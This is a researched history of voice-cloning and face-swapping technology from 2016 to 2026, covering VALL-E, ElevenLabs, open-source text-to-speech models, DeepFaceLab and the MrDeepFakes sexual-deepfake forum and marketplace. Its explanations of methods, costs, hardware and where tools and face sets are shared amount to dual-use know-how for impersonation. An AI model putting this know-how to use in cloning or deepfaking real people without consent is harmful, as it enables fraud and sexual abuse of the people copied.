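*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2023) describes Microsoft's VALL-E, which also treats speech as a string of codes for a language model to predict. The codes come from EnCodec, a neural codec that other researchers had published in 2022. A neural codec is a pair of networks that compress audio into a small file and then restore it.

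Take ten seconds of speech. At 24,000 samples per second, this is a list of 240,000 numbers. EnCodec's first network merges every 320 samples into one frame, which leaves

240,000 / 320 = 750 frames.

It describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a numbered list of 1,024 sound patterns. The first code identifies the pattern closest to the frame. The second identifies the pattern closest to the remaining error, and each later code corrects what is still left, much as a length can be recorded in metres, then centimetres, then millimetres. Ten seconds of speech becomes a table of 750 rows and 8 columns, or 6,000 codes. Since choosing one of 1,024 patterns takes ten bits, the table takes up 60,000 bits, one sixty-fourth the size of the original recording at 16 bits per sample. EnCodec's second network can turn the table back into sound, even for a speaker whose voice was not in its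 training data.

The first column holds most of the information, including much of what identifies the speaker, and VALL-E uses a dedicated language model to generate it. The model predicts the codes from top to bottom, basing each one on the text, the sample of the target's voice and all the codes before it. WaveNet also generated sound one step at a time, but it needed 240,000 steps for ten seconds of speech, while this model needs 750.

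To clone someone, the user supplies a three-second recording, its transcript and the new sentence. EnCodec turns the recording into 225 rows of codes. The language model receives the two texts joined together, with the first column of those 225 rows as the beginning of its answer, and continues from there. It keeps the speaker's voice because it was trained on 10-to-20-second stretches of audiobooks. The narrator rarely changes mid-sentence, so the best guess for the next code was always one in the same voice. For the same reason, the model preserves anger in the speaker's tone or the echo of the room.

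A second model then fills in columns two to eight. It predicts each column in a single pass, using the text, the sample and the columns already finished, so it takes seven passes however long the speech is. EnCodec's second network turns the completed table into audio.

Wang and colleagues tested the sample's contribution by withholding it from the first model but still giving it to the second. The automatic likeness score fell from 0.585 to 0.236, which suggests that the first column determines much of the likeness to the speaker.

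### Sixty thousand hours of public audiobooks

Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on LibriLight, a collection of 60,000 hours of English audiobooks by about 7,000 speakers, published in 2020. By their count, earlier text-to-speech systems had used at most 600 hours. LibriLight has no transcripts, so they trained a speech recogniser on 960 hours of transcribed public recordings and used it to transcribe the audiobooks, with some errors. Training VALL-E took sixteen data-centre graphics cards.

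Listeners then compared the results with YourTTS, using three seconds of each target's voice.

| Likeness, 1 to 5 | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | VCTK (varied accents) |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.50 | 4.29 |
| VALL-E | 4.38 | 3.81 |
| YourTTS | 3.45 | 3.70 |

On audiobook readers, VALL-E scored 0.93 points higher than YourTTS and closed almost nine tenths of the gap between YourTTS and real speech. On VCTK it gained only 0.11. YourTTS had an advantage there because it had trained on 49 of the 60 test speakers, but VALL-E also fell well short of the real recordings, which Wang and colleagues blamed on a lack of accented speakers in LibriLight. A fraudster trying to clone a Glaswegian accent from a three-second recording would therefore have had much less success than the audiobook result implies.

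The gain in naturalness was smaller. On a scale from −3 to 3, listeners rated VALL-E 0.12 above YourTTS for the audiobook voices, and real recordings 0.17 above VALL-E. Some words in VALL-E's speech were unclear, repeated or missing. Only 12 people judged naturalness, and only six judged likeness. VALL-E also had a new design and was trained on a hundred times more speech than earlier systems, so the test can't separate their effects.

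Microsoft withheld the trained model, but the codec was available off the shelf, the recordings were public, and the paper described the method in detail, including the number of layers and the learning rate. Rebuilding VALL-E required competent engineers and access to some graphics cards, but no private data like the voice searches that had kept Google ahead in 2018.

### ElevenLabs puts it behind a web form

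On 23 January 2023, the London start-up ElevenLabs opened a test version of its speech service to the public. Piotr Dabkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, who had worked at the data company Palantir, had founded the company the year before and raised $2 million. They wanted to dub films and videos into other languages while keeping the original speaker's voice. In its launch statement, ElevenLabs (2023) announced its own cloning model, which needed no fine-tuning and worked from samples as short as five seconds. It called this "a feat previously unheard of", although Google had cloned voices from about five seconds of audio in 2018, with results that sounded much less like the original speaker.

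Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice's Motherboard, found that in practice the website asked for more, a clean recording of over a minute, and that signing up was quick. Lajka (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, that people could at first clone voices free and anonymously. Soon after users began abusing the service, the company restricted cloning to people who gave payment details.

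Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, tried the service in February. He recounts in *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself* that he uploaded two minutes of himself talking about random things and, a few seconds later, had a voice that would read out whatever he typed. It cost him $5. The copy took breaths, though he hoped it wouldn't fool anyone yet. He used a second service to animate his photograph and had a complete fake lecture in eight minutes, according to WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake*.

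| | Respeecher | Play.ht | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | For the Nixon film, two to three hours of an actor repeating the target | 30 minutes of the target | One or two minutes of the target |
| Wait | Several weeks | A few hours | A few seconds |
| Price in early 2023 | Four to six digits in dollars | Free, or from $39 a month | Free at first, then $5 |

Even the smallest four-digit fee, $1,000, is 200 times what Mollick paid. The price had little room to fall further, and it hasn't fallen since. ElevenLabs now charges $1 for the first month of its cheapest plan with cloning and $6 a month after that, and its free plan no longer lists the feature.

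By 20 June 2023, less than five months after the launch, ElevenLabs had over a million registered users, who had generated more than ten years of audio, according to AIwire's *ElevenLabs Launches New Generative Voice AI Products, Announces $19M Series A Round* (2023). That averages around five minutes each, so many of them probably tried it once and left. The figures come from the company and cover all its speech tools, including the stock voices, so the number of users who cloned a voice is smaller. By January 2024, the total audio generated had passed 100 years, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

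### Whether the research or the product mattered more

Within about a year, a hobbyist, a start-up and one of the world's largest companies each built a system that could copy a voice from a short sample without retraining. Betker's Tortoise came first. Microsoft's VALL-E appeared in the same month as ElevenLabs' service, which was too late to have been the breakthrough behind it, since ElevenLabs had spent 2022 developing its own models. Betker and Microsoft used the same central idea, a language model trained on tens of thousands of hours of speech. ElevenLabs disclosed too little about its design to tell whether it did the same. If any one of these groups had given up, the technique would still have arrived at nearly the same time.

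Better models were still necessary, because convenience alone had not been enough. Corentin Jemine's free program of 2019 had a graphical interface, and Descript had been selling a polished cloning service since 2020. Neither let the general public make convincing copies of other people's voices, because Jemine's program didn't sound good enough and Descript only allowed customers to clone voices whose owners had consented.

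But a better model achieves little by itself, as Tortoise shows. It had been free to download for most of a year when ElevenLabs launched, but using it required an NVIDIA graphics card, some confidence with a command line, and several clips of the target cut to length and saved in the right format. Users then had to wait for each sentence. ElevenLabs replaced these steps with an upload button. The Verge, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, credited the service with "a potent combination of speed, quality, and availability". Speed and availability depend on product design and engineering at least as much as on research. Some of the appeal may also have come from better speech than Tortoise's, but this is hard to judge because the launch statement contains no listening scores.

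The product was the decisive step in the spread of voice cloning, if spread means growth in the number of people able to use it. Research had made good cloning possible for people who could run a model themselves, and a web form made it available to anyone with a browser and $5. Others could easily take the same step. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, found that many cloning platforms were free and that the rest rarely charged more than $5 a month. Lajka's colleagues at the Associated Press used a free online model instead of ElevenLabs to imitate the voices of Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes.

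## 2023 to 2026: free, downloadable voice models catch up

Microsoft had not released VALL-E, but outsiders began copying it within days of its January 2023 paper. A developer known as enhuiz created the first files of *An unofficial PyTorch implementation of VALL-E* (enhuiz, 2023) on 11 January. By 19 January, the code could train both of VALL-E's language models. Its only included example had memorised a single recording, and enhuiz described that example as "not usable".

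### Copies of VALL-E

Feiteng Li, who publishes as lifeiteng, released a fuller version in April. Its heading in *VALL-E 1.0 Release notes* (2023), "Reproduce the results of the paper", overstated the result. Li reports in *VALL-E* that the copy's network was the same size as the original's but was trained on 560 hours of speech instead of 60,000, using one graphics card instead of sixteen. The page has audio samples but no scores. Li withheld the trained models "to avoid abuse".

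That precaution lasted four months. On 14 August, Plachtaa (2023) released a trained copy of VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual version of the system. It cloned a voice from three to ten seconds of speech, ran on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, and had an MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The team saw no point in publishing its training code, because that code was no different from Li's. Once Li had published the code, other people could train a model and decide whether to release it.

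This copy was trained on far less data than the original. Plachtaa's *Demo of reproduced VALL-E X* lists 704 hours of English and 598 of Chinese, while Microsoft used over 70,000 and 10,000. The team added 437 hours of Japanese, which Microsoft's training data lacked. It too published samples without scores, so the demonstration shows that the copy worked but not how closely it matched the original's quality.

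In 2024, Bozik, Verberne and Borekens, in *VALL-E Revisited*, reported what such a project involves. They worked at Leiden University and the speech company Daisys, and trained on only 221 hours of clean speech in two languages. Several things went wrong:

- They could not easily tell whether the model was learning. They had to invent a measure that gave credit for the right sound code at a slightly wrong moment, and it sometimes fell while the usual accuracy measures rose.
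- The network that fills in the finer sound codes became unstable when they trained it with less precise arithmetic, a common way to save time and memory.
- The speech was unintelligible until they applied the same mask during generation as in training. A mask controls which parts of the sequence the network can use.
- When they made the model choose its codes more cautiously, it spoke slowly and paused often.

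Bozik and colleagues solved these problems without Microsoft's help. They describe the result as high-quality speech but report no listening or likeness scores either.

The best measured comparison comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Amphion*, a free toolkit for generating audio. They trained a copy of Microsoft's VALL-E on 45,000 hours of public recordings, close to the 60,000 hours used for the original. Each model was given the first three seconds of a recording and continued it. Both scored 0.51 on an automatic measure of voice likeness. The copy had a word error rate of 3.4 percent, against 3.8 percent for Microsoft's model. This rate counts the wrong, missing and extra words in a speech recogniser's transcript of the output, as a percentage of the intended text. The copy was tested on longer clips, so its small lead means little, but the two were probably close. The scores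 were public by September 2024, so a free VALL-E of roughly the original quality took at most 20 months to appear.

The free models that matched VALL-E also shared its faults. *Cross-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection* (2024) compared five zero-shot systems, and the VALL-E system had one of the highest likeness scores but also the most word errors, at 10.1 percent. The paper attributes these errors to the system's design, which predicts one code after another and is relatively unstable.

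### Hobbyists convert voices live

Other amateurs turned to voice conversion. Two free programs from 2023, so-vits-svc and its successor RVC (retrieval-based voice conversion), let anyone with a recent graphics card train a model of a voice and then speak or sing in that voice. *Intro to Modern Voice Conversion AI* is an account by a hobbyist who trained more than 220 voices with RVC in about a year.

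RVC keeps the pitch, energy and pronunciation of the user's performance but replaces the timbre. For the Nixon film, Respeecher had needed an actor to repeat hours of the target's speech. RVC needs only recordings of the target, and the hobbyist trained one voice on dialogue from an old video game. On an RTX 3070 Ti, a gaming graphics card, converting the voice added less than 300 milliseconds of delay, short enough for conversation. In 2017, the speech researcher Timo Baumann had predicted, roughly correctly, that convincing real-time copies would take a few more years.

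The models reproduced some of the target's habits even when the user did not perform them. One of the hobbyist's friends tends to take a sharp breath after speaking, and the model of his voice did the same. Models trained on telephone recordings produced voices that sounded as if they were on the phone. But the user still had to imitate the target's accent and manner of speaking, and some words came out wrong. When a singer went outside the target's range, the output became a croak or a different voice.

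RVC also became easier to use as people shared their work. Members of AI Hub, a community on the chat service Discord, exchanged finished voice models, mostly of singers. Newcomers who downloaded one didn't have to collect recordings or train a model themselves. Discord closed the server on copyright grounds. Other programs automated every step of making a song in someone else's voice, including separating the original vocals from the music.

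Text-to-speech projects also became easier to use. Plachtaa added a graphical interface for people "not comfortable with codes" and online demonstrations for those who didn't want to install anything. By September 2024, the Amphion toolkit had ten interactive demonstrations on public websites. These interfaces and demonstrations removed steps that had required some expertise, much as ElevenLabs' upload button had done, but this software was free and no company checked who was using it.

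### How F5-TTS turns noise into a voice

In October 2024, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Cambridge and the carmaker Geely released *F5-TTS*, a model that was better and faster than the VALL-E copies (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024). They trained it to fill gaps in speech. They hid 70 to 100 percent of each recording's spectrogram, and the network had to restore the hidden part from the remaining sound and the full text. To clone a voice, the program puts the target's clip first and treats the new sentence as the gap. The network fills the gap in the target's voice because, in training, the missing speech came from the same recording as the speech around it.

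It does this by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. Let *x*₁ be the spectrogram of a real recording and *x*₀ a chart of the same size filled with random noise. Training uses blends of the two:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

At *t* = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is speech. As *t* grows, the blend moves in a straight line with a constant velocity, *x*₁ − *x*₀. The network *v* receives the blend, the value of *t* and the context *c* (the text and the audible part of the recording), and has to guess that velocity. Its penalty is the squared error:

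loss = | *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀) |²

When the model generates new speech, there is no real recording to aim for. The program starts from fresh noise, asks the network for a velocity, moves a short distance in that direction, and repeats:

*x* ← *x* + Δ*t* · *v*(*x*, *t*, *c*)

After 32 such steps, the noise has become a spectrogram, and a ready-made vocoder turns it into sound.

At the start, many different recordings could lie at the end of the path, and the network can only guess an average direction. The early steps therefore settle the outline of the speech, including which words come when, and the later ones fill in detail. Chen and colleagues exploit this by taking smaller steps near the beginning. If *u* runs evenly from 0 to 1, they set

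*t* = 1 − cos(π*u*/2)

Halfway through the steps, *u* is 0.5 and *t* is only 0.29, so half of the steps cover the first 29 percent of the path. Spacing the steps this way improved the speech without retraining, and other flow-matching models can use the same trick.

The program also has to match the text to the sound. Many earlier systems used a separate component to decide how long each sound should last. F5-TTS instead pads the list of letters with filler symbols until it is as long as the spectrogram, and the network works out the timing. It estimates the total length from the clip. If the speaker takes four seconds to say 50 characters, a 100-character sentence gets eight seconds. The padding idea came from a system called E2 TTS. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt that system at a small scale, it failed badly on 7 percent of the test sentences however long they trained it. They changed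 the main network and added a few layers that process the text before it is combined with the sound, which cut the small model's word error rate from 9.63 to 4.17 percent.

VALL-E needs 750 sequential steps to generate ten seconds of speech. F5-TTS takes 32 steps for a passage of any length, though it runs the network twice per step, with and without the context, to strengthen the context's influence. On an RTX 3090, the type of gaming card James Betker used to train Tortoise, F5-TTS generated ten seconds of speech in about three seconds. Using 16 steps halved the time but slightly reduced accuracy.

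Chen and colleagues tested the model on English recordings from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' speech. Listeners rated the clones 3.89 out of 5 for likeness and the real recordings 3.91. The automatic likeness score showed a wider gap, 0.67 against 0.73. Listeners also rated the clones slightly more natural than the real recordings, though recordings that volunteers make on their own microphones are easier to beat than professional narration. The model offered no fine control over emotion. The researchers released the code and trained weights, and in their ethics statement they called watermarks and a detection model imperative.

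### Public recordings replace private ones

Training F5-TTS took a little over a week on eight data-centre graphics cards. The 95,000 hours of speech came from *Emilia* (2024), a public collection released three months earlier. The full collection had 101,000 hours in six languages, and it included spontaneous speech because the recordings came from the internet instead of audiobooks. *Emilia* also came with the software used to prepare it, which turned an hour of raw audio into labelled training clips in a few minutes. Betker had built a similar pipeline alone for Tortoise, but now anyone could download one. *Emilia* (2025) used the same software to expand the collection to 216,000 hours.

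Kim, Chung and colleagues went further in *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026), combining eleven public sources into 615,000 hours of English speech, over half of it from YouTube videos. For the videos, they used free programs to remove music, separate the speakers, cut the speech into clips of three to thirty seconds and transcribe it. They then scored every clip in the combined collection for noise, silence and transcript errors, and removed the worst 15 percent. Removing half made the resulting models worse, apparently because varied speech helped more than cleaner recordings did.

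They kept the design of F5-TTS so they could see what the data contributed. In one experiment, they trained two models on 47,000 hours of speech each. The model trained on Emilia alone scored 0.558 on an automatic measure of voice likeness across a range of test recordings, and the one trained on a mixture of sources scored 0.605. The amount of speech was the same, so the gain came from its variety.

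Their largest model, with a billion parameters, scored 0.749 for likeness on a standard English test. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, trained on about five million hours of private recordings, scored 0.715. It made fewer word errors, 1.46 percent against 1.78. In 2018, an outsider relying on public recordings would have achieved about two fifths less likeness than Google did. Eight years later, a model trained on public recordings could beat a leading privately trained model on likeness.

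Computing power was a larger obstacle, since the billion-parameter model took about 9,000 hours of processing on NVIDIA's B200, an expensive data-centre chip. But only Kim and colleagues had to pay for it, because they published the recordings, the filtering software, the training code and the finished model. Some of the collections in the pool forbid commercial use, but that is unlikely to deter fraudsters.

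### What a user could download in 2026

*X-Voice* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own model with several others released by spring 2026. It measures speed on a single RTX 4090, a top-end gaming card.

| Model | Parameters | Languages | Hours of training speech | Time to make ten seconds of speech | Automatic likeness, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 0.3 billion | 2 | 95,000 | 0.7 seconds | 0.66 |
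| X-Voice | 0.4 billion | 30 | 420,000 | 0.7 seconds | 0.65 |
| OmniVoice | 0.8 billion | Over 600 | 581,000 | 2 seconds | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.7 billion | 10 | Over 5 million | 17.5 seconds | 0.71 |
| Fish Audio S2 | 4 billion | 80 | Over 10 million | 48 seconds | 0.65 |
| MOSS-TTS | 8 billion | 20 | Over 1 million | 6.4 seconds | 0.69 |

Some of the likeness scores come from the models' own developers. The slow time for Qwen3-TTS is for its larger model, run one sentence at a time.

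OmniVoice had the highest likeness score, slightly above the 0.73 of real recordings, even though it has a tenth of the parameters of MOSS-TTS. It generates its sound codes in parallel instead of one after another. Its developers started from the weights of a text language model, and *OmniVoice* reports that this made the speech easier to understand.

X-Voice started from the published weights of F5-TTS. Xu and colleagues first trained it further on public recordings in 30 languages. This version still needed a transcript of the target's clip, which is hard to get for a language with few written resources. To remove that need, they used it to generate 10,500 hours of cloned speech. They then trained the model to reproduce a real recording of each speaker from a cloned clip without its transcript, so that it learned to copy a voice from sound alone. The final model can generate Italian speech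 in the voice of someone who has only been recorded in Korean. Xu and colleagues released the model and all the training recordings.

### How good the evidence is

The most convincing result for Qwen3-TTS comes from a rival team, which had little reason to flatter it. Xu and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each language to rate likeness on 20 samples from each model. In all ten languages that Qwen3-TTS covers, the raters scored its clones higher than real recordings of the same person. In English, the clones scored 4.60 and the real recordings 4.23. However, clones have a built-in advantage in such comparisons.

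Their own model, X-Voice, did less well. Its first-stage version matched or beat real recordings in nine of 30 languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish. In Swedish it scored 2.65, against 3.55 for the real recordings, and in Japanese 2.72 against 4.34. OmniVoice came out too late for this listening test, so the ratings don't cover most of its 600 languages. The evidence that free models have caught up is much stronger for English than for Latvian.

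There is less evidence about how free models compare with commercial services. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports a test by the French company Mistral of its own open model, which has four billion parameters, against two models from ElevenLabs. Voxtral had clearly higher automatic likeness scores, but Mistral found that the scores were an unreliable guide to listeners' opinions. The ElevenLabs model that did better on most automatic measures did worse with listeners.

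Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch. The automatic likeness scores of the eight open models they tested varied widely, from 0.542 to 0.695, but listeners rated all eight between 3.53 and 3.70 out of 5. Either the automatic scores measure something people barely notice, or the listeners, who did not know the speakers, could not tell a good copy from a very good one.

The best closed systems may still score higher than open ones on automatic tests of likeness. In June 2024, ByteDance reported scores of 0.762 and 0.790 for two versions of Seed-TTS, and none of the open models in Kim and colleagues' comparison had reached either by May 2026. But another real recording of the same speaker scores only about 0.73 on that test. Once a clone scores higher than that, a further 0.04 is unlikely to help anyone deceive a listener.

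The free models had a more serious weakness with poor source material. Kim and colleagues also cloned voices from clips of unscripted conversation recorded in uncontrolled settings. Qwen3-TTS had a word error rate of 3.4 percent with clean studio clips but 79 percent with the conversational ones. F5-TTS's rate with the conversational clips was 136 percent, which is possible because extra words count as errors. Kim and colleagues' own model had a rate of 5.6 percent on the same clips. Fraudsters often work from clips like these, such as speech taken from a video. Someone making a recording in advance can easily hear garbled speech, discard it and try again, but that would be harder on a live call.

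Goodarzi and colleagues ran one of the few tests by people with no model to promote. They used OmniVoice to clone children's voices and trained a speech recogniser on the cloned speech. This reduced the share of words it got wrong on real children's speech from 19.8 percent to 16.4 percent. Training on real recordings reduced it to 8.8 percent, so the clones gave less than a third of the improvement. To explain the gap, the researchers point to differences in rhythm and articulation. They had also removed every "um" and "uh" from the text, which may have made the cloned speech more fluent than real children's speech.

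By 2026, free models could clone a voice in English from a clean clip well enough that listeners who didn't know the speaker rated the clone as highly as the real person. Commercial services may still be better at expressing emotion or handling difficult recordings, but no independent test cited here settles that.

### From a browser tab to a by-product

By August 2026, people could clone a voice for free without installing any software. A Microsoft employee who works on the company's Defender security software tried a website that does the cloning inside the user's browser, and described it in *Attack Technique*. After he recorded himself reading a paragraph, the page downloaded just over a gigabyte of models and took 60 to 150 seconds to produce each sentence at the "high quality" setting. He thought people who had heard him speak would find the result "pretty plausible", although it lacked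 his usual hesitations and read "can't" as "can tee".

This was one man's opinion of his own voice, and the tool was slower than a program running on a good graphics card. But it matters because it runs in the user's browser. ElevenLabs can ask for payment details, refuse a customer or keep a record of what someone generated. With a browser tool, no server has to receive the text or the finished speech, so investigators have fewer traces to follow.

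The same month, researchers at Kandinsky Lab in Moscow gave the ability to a model built for something else. Their system generated video with a matching soundtrack from a written description, but the user could not choose whose voice spoke in it. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, made two changes. They placed a short clip of the target at the start of the soundtrack, where the model could refer to it while generating the rest. They also took a speaker embedding *e* of 1,024 numbers from the published encoder of Qwen3-TTS, and used it to adjust the model's internal description *h* of each moment of sound:

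*h* ← *h* · (1 + *γ*) + *β*, where (*γ*, *β*) = *W e*

The new layer is the matrix *W*, which has about 1.8 million weights at the dimensions given in the paper, in a model with billions. *W*'s weights all start at zero, so *γ* and *β* do too, and the equation initially leaves *h* unchanged. The model can then learn to use the embedding gradually without first losing what it learned earlier.

On 674 test sentences in the voices of 30 English speakers, the five-billion-parameter version had higher likeness scores than Qwen3-TTS and four other systems under three recognition models. But it got 5.8 percent of words wrong, compared with 0.7 to 1.1 percent for the dedicated speech models. Mikheev and colleagues did not ask listeners to judge the clones. They fine-tuned the entire model along with the single layer mentioned in the paper's full title.

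Even so, the change was small compared with building a voice cloner from scratch. The original model had already learned how voices sound from its training videos, and the encoder was free to download. NAVA, another audio-video model in the comparison, can also copy a voice from a clip, and its weights are public. Its clones were less accurate than those of the best speech models, but its users get voice cloning as one feature of a video generator.

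## 2017 to 2026: face swapping moves from a forum to live video

In 2016, when the first version of WaveNet needed hours of computing for each second of speech, a desktop computer could already change a person's expression in a video as it played. Face cloning began to spread in late 2017 through an anonymous Reddit user, who used a different method that other hobbyists could run themselves.

### Two laboratory systems

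Face2Face lets an actor at a webcam control the face of a person in an existing clip, called the target. It appeared at a 2016 conference, and Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2020) later posted a version of the paper, *Face2Face*. The program fits an adjustable three-dimensional model to both faces, with 80 numbers for shape, 80 for skin and 76 for expression. It measures how the actor's expression differs from the actor's resting face, makes the corresponding change to the target's face, and blends the result into the original frame. It fills in the inside of the mouth using the best-fitting frame from the target's own footage.

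On a desktop computer with a Titan X graphics card, Face2Face ran at about 28 frames per second on YouTube clips of Barack Obama, Vladimir Putin and others. Learning a new face took about 20 seconds. Beards, long hair and hard shadows caused problems, and a clip in which the target hardly moved did not contain enough different mouth shapes. The program changed only the target's expression, so it could not put the target into a new scene.

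A year later, *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) showed how to control a face with sound alone. A neural network learned which mouth shapes go with which sounds, and the system drew a matching mouth and pasted it into old footage of the president. The researchers chose Obama because his 300 weekly addresses gave them 17 hours of public, high-definition video in which he faces the camera and speaks in the same serious tone.

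Preparing that footage took two weeks on ten computers, although training the network took only two or three hours. Producing a 66-second speech took 45 minutes on one processor core, or three minutes on 24. The researchers trained the network on three minutes, one hour, seven hours and 14 hours of footage, and the lip movements improved with each increase. The method therefore suited few people other than a president with eight years of uniform recordings.

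### A Reddit account and a packaged program

In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces swapped in. Motherboard, VICE's technology site, reported on them in December. According to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*, members of the new forum r/deepfakes had turned the method into a user-friendly program called FakeApp by mid-January 2018. The Next Web (2018) reported on 25 January that a Reddit user other than "deepfakes" had written FakeApp, aiming to reduce a swap to one button, and that the community had grown to 15,000 members in six weeks.

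Face swapping took weeks to go from a first demonstration to a packaged program, and FakeApp's users had the same method and the same kind of pictures as the person who had started the craze. Voice cloning spread more slowly. A year passed between Google's 2018 paper and Corentin Jemine's public code, and his program's speech sounded worse than Google's samples.

Some users swapped faces as a joke. *Deepfakes Chronologie* records that a user called derpfakes put Nicolas Cage's face on Amy Adams in *Man of Steel* and on Harrison Ford in *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. But swapping faces at the press of a button was still only a goal. Samantha Cole, the Motherboard editor who broke the story, told NPR in an interview republished by KQED that a swap took hundreds of photographs of one face and a few hours of training.

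### One encoder and two decoders

The method uses two kinds of network. An encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short code, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. To put person A's face on person B, the program trains one encoder *E* on both people, but gives each of them a separate decoder, *D*ₐ and *D*ᵦ. If *a* is a picture of A and *b* a picture of B, training reduces the sum of two errors:

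loss = difference(*D*ₐ(*E*(*a*)), *a*) + difference(*D*ᵦ(*E*(*b*)), *b*)

In training, each decoder only ever redraws its own person. Since the encoder has to serve both, its code comes to describe what their pictures have in common, such as the direction of the head, the opening of the mouth and the position of the eyes. Each decoder supplies what is peculiar to one face. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of B and sends the code to the wrong decoder:

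swapped face = *D*ₐ(*E*(*b*))

The output is A's face with B's expression. A and B never have to be filmed making the same expression, so old interviews and films can serve as raw material. Respeecher's voice conversion for the Nixon film, by contrast, required an actor to repeat thousands of clips.

The drawback is that the program has to learn each face from scratch. If the training pictures don't show A laughing in profile, the decoder has no basis for drawing that. It therefore needs pictures of A from many angles, with many expressions and in different lighting, and has to go through them repeatedly before its blurry output shows clear skin and teeth. A decoder trained on A can't draw a third person, so the user has to collect pictures of that person and train again.

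### DeepFaceLab and the forum that taught people to use it

DeepFaceLab, a free program whose code appeared in 2018, became the standard tool. Its developers were mostly freelancers. The paper *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into three stages. The program finds and aligns the faces in both videos, trains the networks, and then blends each new face into its frame, matching the skin colour and sharpening the result. The paper also offers a second network design because the basic one, which has two decoders, loses too much of the original scene's lighting.

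Petrov and colleagues compare their program to a point-and-shoot camera and report that it works on a graphics card with only 2 gigabytes of memory. They tested it against older programs using one GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card, and about three hours of training. But the faces in that test were only 96 by 96 pixels, a size they chose to make the comparison with low-resolution videos fair. A face that fills the screen in a high-definition film is about ten times as tall.

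The program's users evidently found it harder to use than a camera. Most of them met on MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes that opened eight days after Reddit removed r/deepfakes in February 2018. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues collected over 5,000 discussion threads from the site's first three and a half years for *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (2023). Technical help was the largest topic, at 42 percent of threads. It had also been the largest topic on r/deepfakes, at 49 percent.

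They also traced how a beginner would reach the forum. Of 30 YouTube tutorials they sampled, 17 linked to DeepFaceLab or its sister program for live video, DeepFaceLive, and videos that linked to or mentioned these tools had 87 percent of all the views. DeepFaceLab's own page linked to the forum eight times. Beginners had few other places to ask for help, so someone who only wanted to put Nicolas Cage in a film could easily end up learning from pornographers. A search for DeepFaceLab on Stack Overflow, the main question-and-answer site for programmers, returned 15 questions, six of which had answers.

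From the beginning of 2020 to August 2021, the forum averaged about 725 posts a month, less than a tenth of the activity on r/deepfakes at its peak. It grew rapidly afterwards. Han, Li and colleagues report in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) that it had about 611,000 public profiles by November 2023. They found that 81 percent of question threads got a reply, half of them within about three and a half hours. Accounts less than 45 days old had started 39 percent of those threads, so much of the teaching went to newcomers.

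Moderators told these beginners that the pictures mattered most, and recommended between 3,000 and 15,000 images of each face. Members saved one another this work by sharing ready-made sets. Han and colleagues found 711 threads about sharing sets, and members asked for money in only two of them. Requests for a set of somebody new were much less successful. Only 40 percent got any reply, and 8 percent got a link to files. The forum had therefore made it easy to copy famous people, but copying a private person still took a lot of work.

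Hardware was a smaller but not trivial barrier. An experienced moderator recommended a gaming graphics card with 11 or 12 gigabytes of memory. Members who could not afford one used cloud computers for free, and one reported that a job that took a day at home took an hour in the cloud.

People who did not want to learn face swapping could pay someone else to do it. Han and colleagues counted 830 public requests offering payment, nearly all for sexual videos, and 95 percent got a reply. The average asking price was $87.50, but only 58 posts named a price because most bargaining took place in private. Prices ranged from $1 for one minute of simple footage to $1,500 for a difficult film scene.

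Because of the market, more people can obtain a deepfake than can make one. About 1,900 people had uploaded videos to the site, and 657 of them accounted for more than 95 percent of the total. The site's other users watched, requested or bought videos.

### What the best results still took

Chris Umé, a visual-effects artist who co-wrote the DeepFaceLab paper, went on to make the widely seen videos of a fake Tom Cruise. Anyone could download DeepFaceLab, but hardly any of its users could have made those videos, because a convincing swap also depends on casting, acting, lighting and hours of correction by hand.

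The forum's experts said much the same about harder commissions. When a buyer wanted a swap in a complicated film scene, a moderator replied that no AI method could do it. He advised hiring someone from film or television for at least $500 to $1,500, and thought the job would take even a professional two weeks. Moderators also warned buyers that $10 to $50 would not buy good work. They had an interest in saying so because they sold their own services, but in an earlier experiment that Han and colleagues cite, people without expertise also got poor-looking results, though they made the deepfakes fairly easily.

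Between 2018 and 2022, free software let a patient amateur make a recognisable face swap, but making one that looked real under close inspection still took a specialist.

### Bringing one photograph to life

Animation was the first method to remove the need for thousands of pictures. In 2019, Aliaksandr Siarohin and colleagues presented the First Order Motion Model, which makes a single still image follow the movements in someone else's video. It needs no training on the person in the picture because it has already learned how faces move from many other videos.

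*Low Bandwidth Video-Chat Compression using Deep Generative Models* (2020), a paper on using the method to save data in video calls, gives a compact account of how it works:

1. One network finds ten landmarks in the photograph and the same ten in a frame of the video that supplies the movement. Nobody labels them in advance, and they need not fall on the eyes or the lips. The network settles on whichever points help it to describe the motion.
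2. A second network uses the landmarks to work out where every part of the photograph should go. It also marks the areas that the photograph does not show, such as teeth behind closed lips.
3. An encoder turns the photograph into a grid of features, and the program shifts the grid according to that map.
4. A decoder draws the new frame from the shifted grid and fills in the missing areas.

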